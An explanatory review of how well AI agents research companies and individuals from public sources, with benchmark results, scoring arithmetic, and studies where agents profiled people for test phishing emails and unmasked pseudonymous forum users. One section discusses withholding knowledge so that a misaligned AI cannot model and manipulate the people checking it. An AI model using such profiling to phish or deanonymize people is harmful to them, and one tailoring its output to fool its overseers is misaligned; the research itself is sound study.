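# How well AI agents can research organizations and infrastructure from public sources

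## What it means for an agent to research an organization

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action in the light of it, until it has an answer or gives up. People now point such agents at organizations. They ask who owns a company, who works there, where its sites are and which other firms it depends on. Analysts answered questions like these from public material long before language models existed, and their trade has a name: open-source intelligence, or OSINT. ("Open source" here means that the material is open to anyone. It has nothing to do with open-source software.)

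The official American definition of OSINT comes from *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA released for the US intelligence agencies. It defines OSINT as intelligence that is drawn only from publicly or commercially available information and addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. Commercially available information includes databases that customers pay for. Collected web pages become OSINT only when someone uses them to answer a question.

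Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is older than the web. *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the US practice to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service in 1941. It describes the early work as largely translated foreign press and "gray literature", meaning reports that circulate outside ordinary publishing. The current US strategy ranks OSINT much higher, as "the INT of first resort", or the kind of intelligence to try before any other. The CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT* repeats the phrase.

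### From a question to a report

Accounts of open-source intelligence (OSINT) usually divide the work into collection, processing, analysis, verification and reporting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, adds enrichment and dissemination. In an invented example that illustrates these stages, a user wants to know who supplies Marrowby Biscuits, a family bakery with two sites.

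The agent first collects information by turning the question into a search, looking over the results and opening the pages that seem promising. Sometimes one page answers the question. Often, though, the question is multi-hop, which means the agent must assemble the answer from several sources, with each search depending on the one before. To find out whether Marrowby's boxes come from a group that also owns a paper mill, for example, the agent has to find the box maker, then the box maker's owner, then the owner's other businesses. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole chain right about 73% of the time.

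Processing turns prose into records. For example, if a local newspaper reports that a mill has delivered the first flour to Marrowby's new silo, the agent extracts the supplier, customer, product and date. It then has to decide whether the "Marrowby Foods" in a trade directory is the same firm. Deciding whether two names or records refer to the same person or company is called entity resolution. The agent may merge two firms that share a name and attribute the other firm's staff and suppliers to Marrowby, or it may split one firm into two and miss a real connection.

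During analysis, the agent connects the records, often in a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are organizations, products or sites and whose links are the relationships between them. The agent can then find facts in the graph that no single page states, such as that Marrowby's mill and its box maker have the same parent company.

To verify a finding, the agent checks whether a second, independent source supports it and how old the pages are. Two news sites that reprint the same press release count as one source. Checking also catches hallucinations, which are statements by the model that its sources do not support. For example, a language model can name a plausible supplier for a bakery without having read about one.

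The last step is to write the report and record its provenance, meaning which source supports which claim. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes a US standard, ICS 206-01, that sets stricter rules for how intelligence analysts cite public and commercial information. Provenance matters even more with an agent, because without a source the reader cannot tell whether the agent just read the mill's name on a web page or learned it in training, possibly years ago.

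A human team might work through these stages in order, but an agent mixes them. It starts a new search when it finds a name during extraction, and it returns to collection when a check fails.

### Knowledge that someone can act on

Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how particular organizations are built and run, including who works for them, what they own, and whom they depend on. Operational knowledge is institutional knowledge that is accurate and specific enough to act on. For example, knowing that Marrowby buys its flour from a mill in the next county is enough for a school essay on the local economy. A haulage firm that wants to offer Marrowby a better price for transport also needs to know which mill it is, whether the contract is still running, and which department decides. A five-year-old supplier list could be useless to the firm even if it was accurate when written.

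The same gap exists for physical sites. Many plants run on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An agent that learns from a trade magazine that a plant has such computers is still very far from knowing how to run the plant.

The four-level scale below is for comparing studies that measure quite different things. The scale was created for this reference, and the studies were not designed around it.

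| Level | What the agent does | Marrowby Biscuits | What a study must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a fact | The year in which the second bakery opened | The answer is correct |
| 2 | Compiles a profile | Owners, sites, product lines, size of the workforce, management posts | Most entries are correct and few are missing |
| 3 | Links several organizations | The mill and the box maker share a parent, which also supplies two rival bakeries | The links are correct, as well as the names |
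| 4 | Supplies information that an action then depends on | The closing date for bids on the flour contract, by which a rival mill sends in its offer | Somebody acted, and the information mattered to the action |

Levels 1 to 3 roughly reflect how much work the research takes. Level 4 depends on whether an action relies on the information, so a single date can reach it, as when the rival mill's bid fails if the date is wrong. A researcher can grade the lower levels with an answer key, but grading level 4 requires an action, or at least a test in which the next step works only if the information is right. The user may take that action, or the agent may if it can send messages or run programs as well as search.

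### Scoring a list

Most of the tasks that matter here produce a list of suppliers, staff or sites. The list can include wrong items or leave out correct ones. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the agent found.

Suppose the agent lists 10 suppliers for Marrowby. Eight are right, and the true number of suppliers is 16. Precision is 8/10, or 0.80. Recall is 8/16, or 0.50. Researchers often fold the two into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

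F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

The ordinary average would be similar, at 0.65. The harmonic mean is more useful when precision and recall are far apart. An agent that correctly names one supplier and then stops has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 1/16. Its F1 is 0.12, whereas the ordinary average would be a respectable-looking 0.53.

F1 has two weaknesses here. First, calculating it requires the true number of suppliers, and there may be nobody outside the company who knows it. Researchers therefore have to score against an incomplete reference list, and a correct supplier missing from that list counts as an error. Second, F1 doesn't reflect what the user wants to do with the results. Someone mapping an industry can tolerate two wrong names in ten, but an F1 of 0.62 is little help to someone who is about to sign a contract with one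 of the ten and needs to know whether that one is correct.

### Withheld knowledge and web access

The question has a particular edge in AI safety, because some researchers have proposed to make AI systems safer by keeping them ignorant.

The fullest argument comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who urged more work on advanced AI that contains no models of human beings. Their main example is a system that designs a city's transit network. A design that looks good to the people checking it is decent evidence of a good design if the system has no information about what people approve of, but a system with a detailed model of its checkers may have fitted the design to their judgement. They add that a system with a good psychological model of people has most of what it needs to manipulate them if a bug leads it to do so. *An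 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a similar scheme, "STEM AI", which would train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems and use transparency tools to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes removing only documents about the model's own inner workings and the techniques people use to detect and stop a misaligned system, on the view that this would greatly improve safety with almost no loss of general ability.

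Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge serious difficulties. A system with no information about what people want is hard to use well, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who wrote them. Web access adds another problem. A model trained only on mathematics would contain no information about companies, agencies or job titles, but it could look them up with a search tool.

How much this undermines the proposals depends on the kind of knowledge. An agent can find out from a web page who runs a purchasing department more easily than it can get a working sense of how that person will react to an offer, and Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about the second kind of knowledge. Institutional knowledge is mostly the first kind, such as names, positions and dependencies, so web access would probably restore it soonest.

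Experiments on dangerous technical knowledge suggest the same thing. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data and cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, relative to a random-guessing baseline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data without certain biology texts. The gap in knowledge largely persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text they had removed. They then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models both closed-book (using only what they had learned in training) and with the relevant abstract provided. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

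O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could have searched for it too, so the model adds little. That is a fair reply when the danger is a malicious user. It doesn't address the danger Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, a system that does something nobody asked for, because in that case the system itself does the searching. A better defence is that filtering lets a provider switch access to the withheld knowledge on and off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest opening a database of sensitive material to trusted users only. For facts about companies, the provider would have to restrict the search tool itself, and few users would accept that.

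Giving a model the right abstract is also much easier than having it find one. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the same tasks, with and without search, to a model that lacks the background knowledge, and ideally also to an ordinary model of the same size. The ordinary model should do much better without search. If the gap closes once both can search, web access has made up for the missing knowledge. If much of the gap remains, withholding the knowledge still has some effect.

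Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained matched pairs of models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with the names of people, places and other entities replaced by placeholders. In the pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens (word fragments), the ordinary model answered 27.3 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly without looking anything up, and the model trained without names answered 2.1 per cent. When both could search Wikipedia, the model trained without names did better, scoring 44.9 per cent against 38.2 on one question set and 61.7 against 55.8 on another. It also searched more often and gave fewer answers that its evidence did not support.

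On this evidence the gap more than closes, but the experiment did not quite test the same tasks with and without search, because the closed-book and search scores come from different question sets. The researchers also fine-tuned the models for each benchmark, the models are tiny by current standards, and Wikipedia is far tidier than the web. The nameless model lacked names but had still read billions of words about how companies in general behave, and a model trained only on mathematics would lack that knowledge too. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model with search beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it, on average across question sets. Search can evidently replace a lot of stored knowledge, but nothing was deliberately withheld from this small model.

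One good reason to think that a model without background knowledge would search badly is that capable agents do much of their searching to check guesses they already have. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how such agents search on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long browsing. One model answered 44.5 per cent of the questions with no tools, given four attempts at each. For every model whose searches the researchers traced, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had just read. When the researchers removed the documents that supported the right answers but left the search tool in place, the model that had scored 44.5 per cent without tools fell to 8.0 per cent.

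The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2 per cent. With search, eleven models current in spring 2026 scored between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent, compared with 51 to 77 per cent on the older questions, although human searchers found the two sets about equally hard. The agents could learn facts they had not known, but they still had their other knowledge when they searched, including what a company is, what a press release looks like and where a supplier is likely to be mentioned.

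## Business research tasks on companies

Each BrowseComp question has one short answer, but businesses that pay for research usually want something less clear-cut, such as an account of their competitors or an estimate of how many people pay for a product. Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) tested agents on this kind of work in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, and as far as they knew, nobody had done so in depth before. They worked at FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI-assisted research and forecasts to clients in finance and consulting, and they based the tasks on clients' requests. They thought the chores in earlier web benchmarks, such as ordering pizzas or finding a product that fitted a description, made up too little of anyone's job to show what agents might be worth.

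### Eight tasks from 2024

The tasks came from competitor analysis, market sizing and several kinds of forecasting. In one, the agent had to list the Chinese AI laboratories that had trained a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *How Reasoning Models Compare on Real-World White-Collar Tasks* (Schwarz, 2024) describes another, in which the agent had to estimate how many people in China had a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year. The agents could search Google, read pages and run Python code, but they couldn't click buttons or look at charts. The researchers tried five models in up to four designs, with or without an explicit plan, and with or without a lead agent that handed subtasks to others.

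Because agents often got partway and then failed, the researchers gave partial credit. For each task they wrote down the strategies that could work and a list of criteria for each strategy. A criterion counted 1 if the agent met it and 1/3 if it partly met it, and the strategy score S was the average over the list. The final answer got its own score E, which was 1, 1/3 or 0. The total was

score = ½ × (best S) + ½ × E

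Suppose an agent meets three of six criteria, partly meets a fourth and gives a wrong answer. S is 3.33/6, or about 0.56, E is 0, and the total is 0.28. The agent gets this credit even though a client would have no use for the answer, so an average score on this scale is higher than the share of jobs the agent finished.

Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did clearly better than those built on GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini well behind. All five models are now obsolete. The best combination was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with delegation and no explicit plan. o1-preview came out slightly ahead only when the researchers picked the best design for each task after seeing the results. Schwarz reports that the agents made real progress but achieved good final results only on the simplest tasks. No human volunteers took the test. It had only eight tasks, with one run per agent on each,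 and Mühlbacher and colleagues warn against reading much into any single result.

### The same work on a frozen web

The live web is awkward for a benchmark of this kind. The right answer to a question about AI laboratories can change when another laboratory trains a large model, and a new article can make a hard question easy. For *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) therefore saved a set of pages for each task, typically between 10,000 and 110,000 depending on the type of task, and gave the agents a search tool that returned only those pages.

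Their first version had 89 tasks of eight types, from finding a single number to compiling a dataset. About 40 per cent came from client work, and another 25 per cent from published research that the researchers blocked the agents from reading. They invented the rest. Some tasks require planning that the question doesn't spell out. For instance, an agent gathering evidence on a company may need to list its main lines of business and look up how each has done recently.

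In May 2025 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 and searched the live web, scored 0.51 out of 1. Bosse and colleagues guessed that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some of the reference answers are subjective or wrong and language models do part of the grading. They thought a smart generalist with plenty of time would also reach 0.8, and this estimate is the only human baseline. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.27, so agents had closed (0.51 − 0.27)/(0.80 − 0.27), or about 45 per cent, of the gap to 0.8 in a year. The researchers called this calculation very crude and, after reading the agents' logs, suspected that it slightly overstated the progress.

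By 10 June 2026 the benchmark had 169 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 led FutureSearch's leaderboard with 0.553. Comparing that score with 0.51 is misleading, because the tasks have changed and the leaderboard uses the frozen web. On the same leaderboard o3 scores 0.452, so the gain is a modest 0.10 or so. Nor has progress been steady, since the newer Opus 4.8 scored 0.502. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, though FutureSearch has run both on a separate set of forecasting questions. The prompts may also matter, because the 2025 scores came from prompts of a few sentences, whereas Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* describes a set-up that instructs models to be as comprehensive as possible.

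The leading agent cost an average of 53 cents and took roughly three minutes per task, while some of the list-building tasks take a person hours or days. At that price, a user can afford to run many tasks even if the results are mediocre, provided there is some way to tell which parts are right.

### One obscure fact, or a table of fifty

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are multi-hop. The answers are hard to find, but an agent can check each candidate against the clues in the question and stop once one fits. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that commercial products have largely saturated the older browsing benchmarks, though the BrowseComp scores in *LiveBrowseComp* still left room for improvement in spring 2026.

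Building a table of firms takes a different ability, because the agent first has to identify every firm that belongs in the table and then fill in the facts about each. The individual facts may be easy to find, but the agent usually can't look up whether its list of firms is complete. *Table-as-Search* (2026) introduces a separate score for identifying the firms, so that researchers can distinguish an agent that missed a firm from one that found it but got its details wrong. On the four-level scale, a BrowseComp question is level 1, and a table of firms consists of many level 2 tasks.

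Wong, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) built the 200 table-filling tasks in *WideSearch*, half in English and half in Chinese. They started from real users' queries on 18 topics, including finance. To illustrate the general problem, they describe an analyst who needs to find every company in a sector that meets certain revenue and growth criteria. The correct tables average 939 cells for the English questions and 2,001 for the Chinese. On average, people took 2.3 hours to fill one in and consulted 44 web pages.

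A table counts toward the main score only if it matches the answer key completely. The researchers also calculated F1 for whole rows and for single cells.

| Who filled in the table | Cells (F1) | Rows (F1) | Whole tables right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one agent | 52.6% | 34.0% | 4.5% |
| o3, several agents | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 62.2% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| One person | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |

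No system scored above 5.1 per cent, but the models tested date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. The human score of 20 per cent is also uncertain, because it represents only four tables out of twenty. Ten people answered two questions each, using any tools they liked, including AI assistants. Wong and colleagues add that several people who check each other's work can score close to 100 per cent. This is almost guaranteed, because people working that way produced the answer key.

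Whole-table scores are so low partly because of arithmetic. Take a table of ten firms with five facts about each, and suppose that each of the 50 cells is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the whole table is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So nearly two in three tables contain a mistake, although the average table has only one wrong cell. An agent would need to get 98.6 per cent of cells right to have an even chance of a perfect table, and 99.8 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance. For a table the size of the average English WideSearch table, an agent that gets 98 per cent of cells right has about six chances in a billion of getting them all right, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right still fails more than half the time.

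Real errors are not independent, which makes a perfect table more likely. If the agent mistakes one firm for another, it will probably get all five cells in that row wrong. If every mistake were like this, each of the ten rows would be either entirely right, with probability 0.98, or entirely wrong. The share of wrong cells would still be 2 per cent, but the chance of a perfect table would rise to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The WideSearch results show some of this clustering. With independent errors, an agent with a cell score near 50 per cent would essentially never complete a table of several hundred cells, yet o3 completed about one in twenty, presumably the easier ones.

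The calculation also assumes the agent starts with the right ten firms. If it missed an eleventh, the table is incomplete even when all 50 cells are correct.

When one cell in a 50-cell table is wrong, the user doesn't know which one. Somebody has to check all 50 to find it, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. This is a reason to score the whole table, even though doing so can seem needlessly harsh when one wrong cell in 50 would be fine for many purposes.

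Repeated attempts don't solve the problem either. Wong and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each question and kept its best result. The cell score rose to nearly 80 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of the tables were completely right in any attempt. Even these figures overstate what a user would get, because the researchers picked the best attempt using the answer key, which a user doesn't have.

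Later benchmarks combine the two abilities. *A-MapReduce* (2026) describes DeepWideSearch, a set of 220 tasks that adds reasoning and verification to table-filling. In each of the 100 tasks of *DeepWeb-Bench*, the agent compares eight entities on eight dimensions, and it often has to calculate the entries from figures in several sources. Each of the 64 cells earns credit separately. If only perfect tables counted, an agent that got each cell right 98 per cent of the time would succeed in about 27 per cent of cases.

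### Where the research goes wrong

The most common complaint is that agents stop too soon. In every part of WideSearch, recall was well below precision, which means the agents' tables were too short. Wong and colleagues found that agents broke the question into too few searches, and that after a failed search they often gave up and answered from incomplete evidence or from memory. A single o3 agent opened about six pages per task, compared with 44 for people. Bosse and colleagues saw o3 say that some data were unavailable and guess without running any searches.

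In the 2025 tests, agents that ran longer did not generally score higher, and on the 2026 leaderboard GPT-5 scored slightly lower at its high effort setting (0.481) than at its low one (0.496). How an agent uses the extra time probably matters more. *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard* (Bosse, 2025) compared commercial tools and found that ChatGPT with o3 comfortably beat OpenAI's Deep Research product. One possible reason, according to the longer paper, is that ChatGPT tended to check its answers before finishing, although the researchers ran each product only once per task.

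Stale data are harder to notice than missing data because an old page looks as authoritative as a new one. Agents looking for a number often found a credible one that was out of date or defined slightly differently. In one example from Bosse and colleagues, an agent found a test result in the paper that introduced the test and mistook it for the current record. An agent can make the same mistake with a company's headcount or the name of its finance director.

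Neither Deep Research Bench nor WideSearch separately counts entity resolution failures, in which an agent confuses firms with similar names. The closest category in WideSearch is misused evidence, where the agent fails to check a source's context and applies a correct fact to the wrong case. Knowing how often agents confuse firms would be useful, because the error makes an entire row wrong while every entry still looks plausible.

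Citations fail in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro once took the wrong economic statistic from a document that also contained the right one, so a reader who followed the link would have found the cited number there. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a document as the original source of a claim, although considering who had published it would have ruled that out. Bosse and colleagues estimate that premature acceptance of a wrong answer accounts for perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of failures in the best models. In their number-finding tasks, an agent earns credit only if it also quotes a supporting passage from a source at least as reliable as the reference. WideSearch instead compares the finished table with an answer key, so a cell that the agent filled from memory can count as correct.

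Forgetting earlier findings was a bigger problem for the agents than inventing information. Bosse and colleagues had o3 examine the logs of six models, with 16 to 32 runs each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 flagged invented information in 1.4 per cent of actions and failure to use something the agent had already found in 11 per cent. Forgetting was also the strongest of three predictors of a low score, ahead of invention and repeated searches, but the three together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

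### Questions with checkable answers

The need for an answer key limits which questions a benchmark can include. The answers in GAIA, an older set of questions for AI assistants, had to stay the same over time, and ordinary online workers had to be able to find them with confidence. Bosse and colleagues argue that GAIA's tasks are therefore often "somewhat contrived" and a poor measure of economically valuable work.

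The objection also applies to WideSearch, even though its questions began as real queries. Wong and colleagues kept only questions whose answers are public, objectively verifiable and stable over time. Many questions in company research fail at least one of these criteria, because suppliers and managers change and many contracts are private. WideSearch therefore doesn't test whether an agent notices that a list of suppliers is out of date or reports that an answer isn't public.

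FutureSearch starts from requests that clients made and has skilled people work out the answers. Agents search a frozen copy of the web, so the correct answers don't change over time. Where a complete list is impossible, the researchers check only for items that any reasonable answer would include. For example, an agent asked about a company's current projects might be allowed to list 15 and have to include the three most prominent. For disputed claims, the researchers compare the agent's probability with an analyst's. If the analyst says 70 per cent and the agent says 50, the agent scores 1 − 0.20/0.70, or about 0.71.

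This makes the tasks more realistic but the answer key less definitive. Bosse and colleagues concede that an agent could lose marks for having better judgement than the analysts. A company's three best-known projects are also the ones an agent is most likely to find, so the score is a poor measure of how well it finds obscure ones. Outsiders can't check most of the key, because FutureSearch, which sells research tools itself, keeps most of the tasks private to prevent them from leaking into training data.

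Another option is to grade the report as a piece of writing, without an answer key. DeepResearchBench, by Du and colleagues, has 100 tasks of this kind. According to *Web$hell* (2026), a language model compares the agent's report with a reference report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following. None of these criteria measures accuracy, so a well-written report that names the wrong supplier could score well. The rubric of *DeepWeb-Bench* seems better suited to companies, because it specifies where the right response is that the information is unavailable. Many private firms don't publish their revenue, and an agent that reports this is more useful than one that supplies a figure anyway.

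None of these benchmarks covers only companies, and the narrower ones, such as SCQA on supply chains and CyberThreat-Eval on hacking groups, cover only part of the subject. The choice of questions also biases the results in a direction that is hard to determine. Stable, public answers make the questions easier than real company research, but Wong and colleagues excluded every question that a model could answer from memory, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten pages. Many everyday questions about a company are that simple. For questions in between, the best guide is the judgement of Bosse and colleagues, who read the logs in 2025 and concluded that agents could already do tasks that take a newcomer to the field about 20 minutes, though not with perfect reliability, as long as the work needed little planning and offered few chances to settle on a wrong answer.

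## Profiles of named employees

Many questions about an organization involve finding a particular person. The haulage firm that wants Marrowby's business needs to know who decides on transport, and may then want that person's job history, colleagues and office number. Such a profile is level 2 on the four-level scale. Researchers can grade it more reliably than most company research because they can check it with the person it describes. Privacy and security researchers have run the main studies, and most of the people profiled work or study at universities.

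### Profiles that fed test emails

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive email written for a particular recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could automate it. The study recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Participants stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing.

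The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. For two of the groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and collaborators. Gathering as much information by hand took the researchers about 23 minutes per person. They judged 45 of the agent's 51 profiles (88 per cent) accurate and sufficient. Another four (8 per cent) concerned the right person but contained little of use, and two (4 per cent) concerned somebody else.

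Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used each profile to write an email. In one of the two groups, a person could correct the profile or the email before it went out.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, one click changes the rate by 4 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 54 per cent runs from roughly 35 to 71 per cent. The control email clearly drew fewer clicks than the other three, but the experiment is far too small to rank those three.

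The experiment also doesn't show how much the profiles contributed. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, knowing little more than that the recipients were students and researchers, and it worked as well as the emails based on individual research. Better writing and a suitable topic could therefore explain most of the gap between 12 and 54 per cent. However, about 40 per cent of those who answered a follow-up question in the two AI groups said personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do badly with a more varied audience, where individual research would matter more. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it. The experiment falls short of level 4 because people acted but might have done so without the profiles.

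Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, came closer to isolating the effect of the research. Sixty people rated emails that models had written for them with and without web search. With search, the share who said they would click rose from 10 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o and from 21.7 to 26.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those increases represent six people and three people, and a stated intention to click is weaker evidence than a real click.

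### Contact details for professors

Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, got their better-known numbers from a different experiment, which covered computer science professors at ten leading universities. Given only a university's name, the agent had to list the professors and then find each one's email address, office, phone number and personal web page. When GPT-4o could both search and follow links, it correctly named 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9 per cent of them and phone numbers for 71.4 per cent.

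The abstract calls the 95.9 per cent a precision, but the denominator is the 570 professors, not the addresses the agent reported. The study's own average of 497.4 correct items for each of the five types of detail, names included, confirms this:

570 × (1 + 0.959 + 0.912 + 0.777 + 0.714) / 5 ≈ 497

The denominator leaves out every professor the agent failed to name. Nobody counted those professors, but another result from the same study gives a minimum. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. So there were at least 795 professors to find, and GPT-4o's agent missed at least 225 of them.

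| Detail | Share of the 570 named professors | Number of professors | Share of at least 795 professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 95.9% | 547 | at most 69% |
| Office | 91.2% | 520 | at most 65% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 443 | at most 56% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 407 | at most 51% |

The scoring was also generous. The researchers asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if any answer matched what they found online, but someone who got five different phone numbers would have to work out which was right. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an agent that got a phone number right only 22 per cent of the time would score 71 per cent, because 1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71. Attempts to find the same person's number probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true rate for a single attempt is likely higher than 22 per cent.

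Web access made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4o averaged 175 correct items for each type of detail. The difference was larger for the professors' students, who are less prominent. GPT-4o mostly invented their names when it had no tools, whereas the agent that could follow links achieved a precision and recall of 0.99. The task was easy once the agent reached the right page, because laboratories publish lists of their members and those lists were also the answer key.

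### Longer profiles from newer models

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University in China tested somewhat newer models, though still from 2025. They built an agent and gave it the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting researchers, all first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. People then checked every fact in the resulting profiles.

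| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Agent on GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent surpasses human experts. It did write more than they did, and with Gemini it cost less than $3 per person. But the experts cited slightly more web pages than the Gemini agent (14.6 against 12.8), so most of the difference is in how much each wrote down. The agent's total also includes conclusions it drew by combining pages. The Gemini agent's average profile contained about seven false statements, the GPT-4.1 agent's about 21, and the experts' none. The experts' shorter profiles could well be more useful to someone who plans to act on one particular fact.

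The study did not measure recall, because the checkers looked only at what the agent had reported. Lin, Pi and colleagues did measure it in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. In February 2026, at the University of California, San Diego, they ran an agent built on Qwen models on ten consenting people, given only their names. Its profiles had a precision of 81 per cent and a recall of 73 per cent, for an F1 of 0.77. A human analyst had a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 93 per cent, for an F1 of 0.94, but took 4.2 hours per person, compared with 1.5 for the agent.

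The comparison favours the analyst because the answer key was based on the manual research, which each subject then reviewed and corrected. The sample of ten people is also very small. Lin and colleagues describe them in one place as members of their own team and in another as recruited volunteers. Most had a substantial academic or professional presence online.

### People who share a name

The San Diego agent had a harder starting point than the others, because a name alone may fit thousands of people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the same name as Marrowby's purchasing manager. In a country of 60 million, that makes 6,000 people. A university with 30,000 staff and students would have about three of them. At a bakery with 150 employees, the chance that a second person has the name is only about 1.5 per cent. Knowing the employer therefore rules out most of the wrong matches in entity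 resolution, and it leaves fewer at a small firm than at a large university. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the affiliations their participants supplied made it easy for the agent to find the right person, even when the name was common.

An affiliation helps less with pages that don't mention it. If a race result or an old conference programme gives the manager's name without an employer, the agent has to decide whether to use the page by comparing other details, such as the town or profession. One mistake tends to lead to others, because an agent that has accepted a page about a stranger may search for that person's employer and find more pages about them. To limit this, the agents in Zhejiang and San Diego kept checking new material against the details they had started with.

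Lin and colleagues also measured how much it helps to clean up the results. In the full version, the agent put its findings into a knowledge graph, merged duplicates and tried to resolve conflicts. Without this stage, precision fell from 81 to 67 per cent and the share of self-contradictory entries rose from 18 to 42 per cent, while recall fell only from 73 to 70 per cent. The clean-up didn't resolve every conflict. In one case, the agent found traces of several American and European universities but no clear account of where the person had studied.

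A contradiction in a profile, such as two full-time jobs in different cities in the same year, suggests that the agent has combined two people. A profile that is entirely about the wrong person may contain no contradictions, and the reader can catch the mistake only by already knowing something about the right person. In the human-assisted group of the phishing study, a person looked for this kind of error and corrected the research in 8 per cent of cases.

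### Anonymous accounts

Employees also write about their work under pseudonyms. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a four-agent system that infers personal attributes from posts on pseudonymous accounts, which is the step before linking an account to a named person.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked the agent to find out who the person was. It correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

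People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these users are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The researchers expect recall to be lower in practice but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same. If so, precision would drop too. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 users, or about 7 in 100. If it made wrong guesses at the same rate about more careful users but identified only 10 in 100 correctly, 10 of every 17 guesses would be right, a precision of about 59 per cent.

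A second test used subjects who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their research, and the agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past projects. It named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. The agent had much more to work with than it would in an ordinary workplace complaint, because these scientists had described specialized projects that may also have appeared in published papers under their names.

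### Staff outside universities

Universities publish staff directories, laboratories list their members, and academic papers include their authors' names and affiliations. Few companies publish comparable information about their whole workforce. An agent could probably find Marrowby's directors and the sales staff who keep their professional profiles up to date, but it might find nothing about the people who run the ovens.

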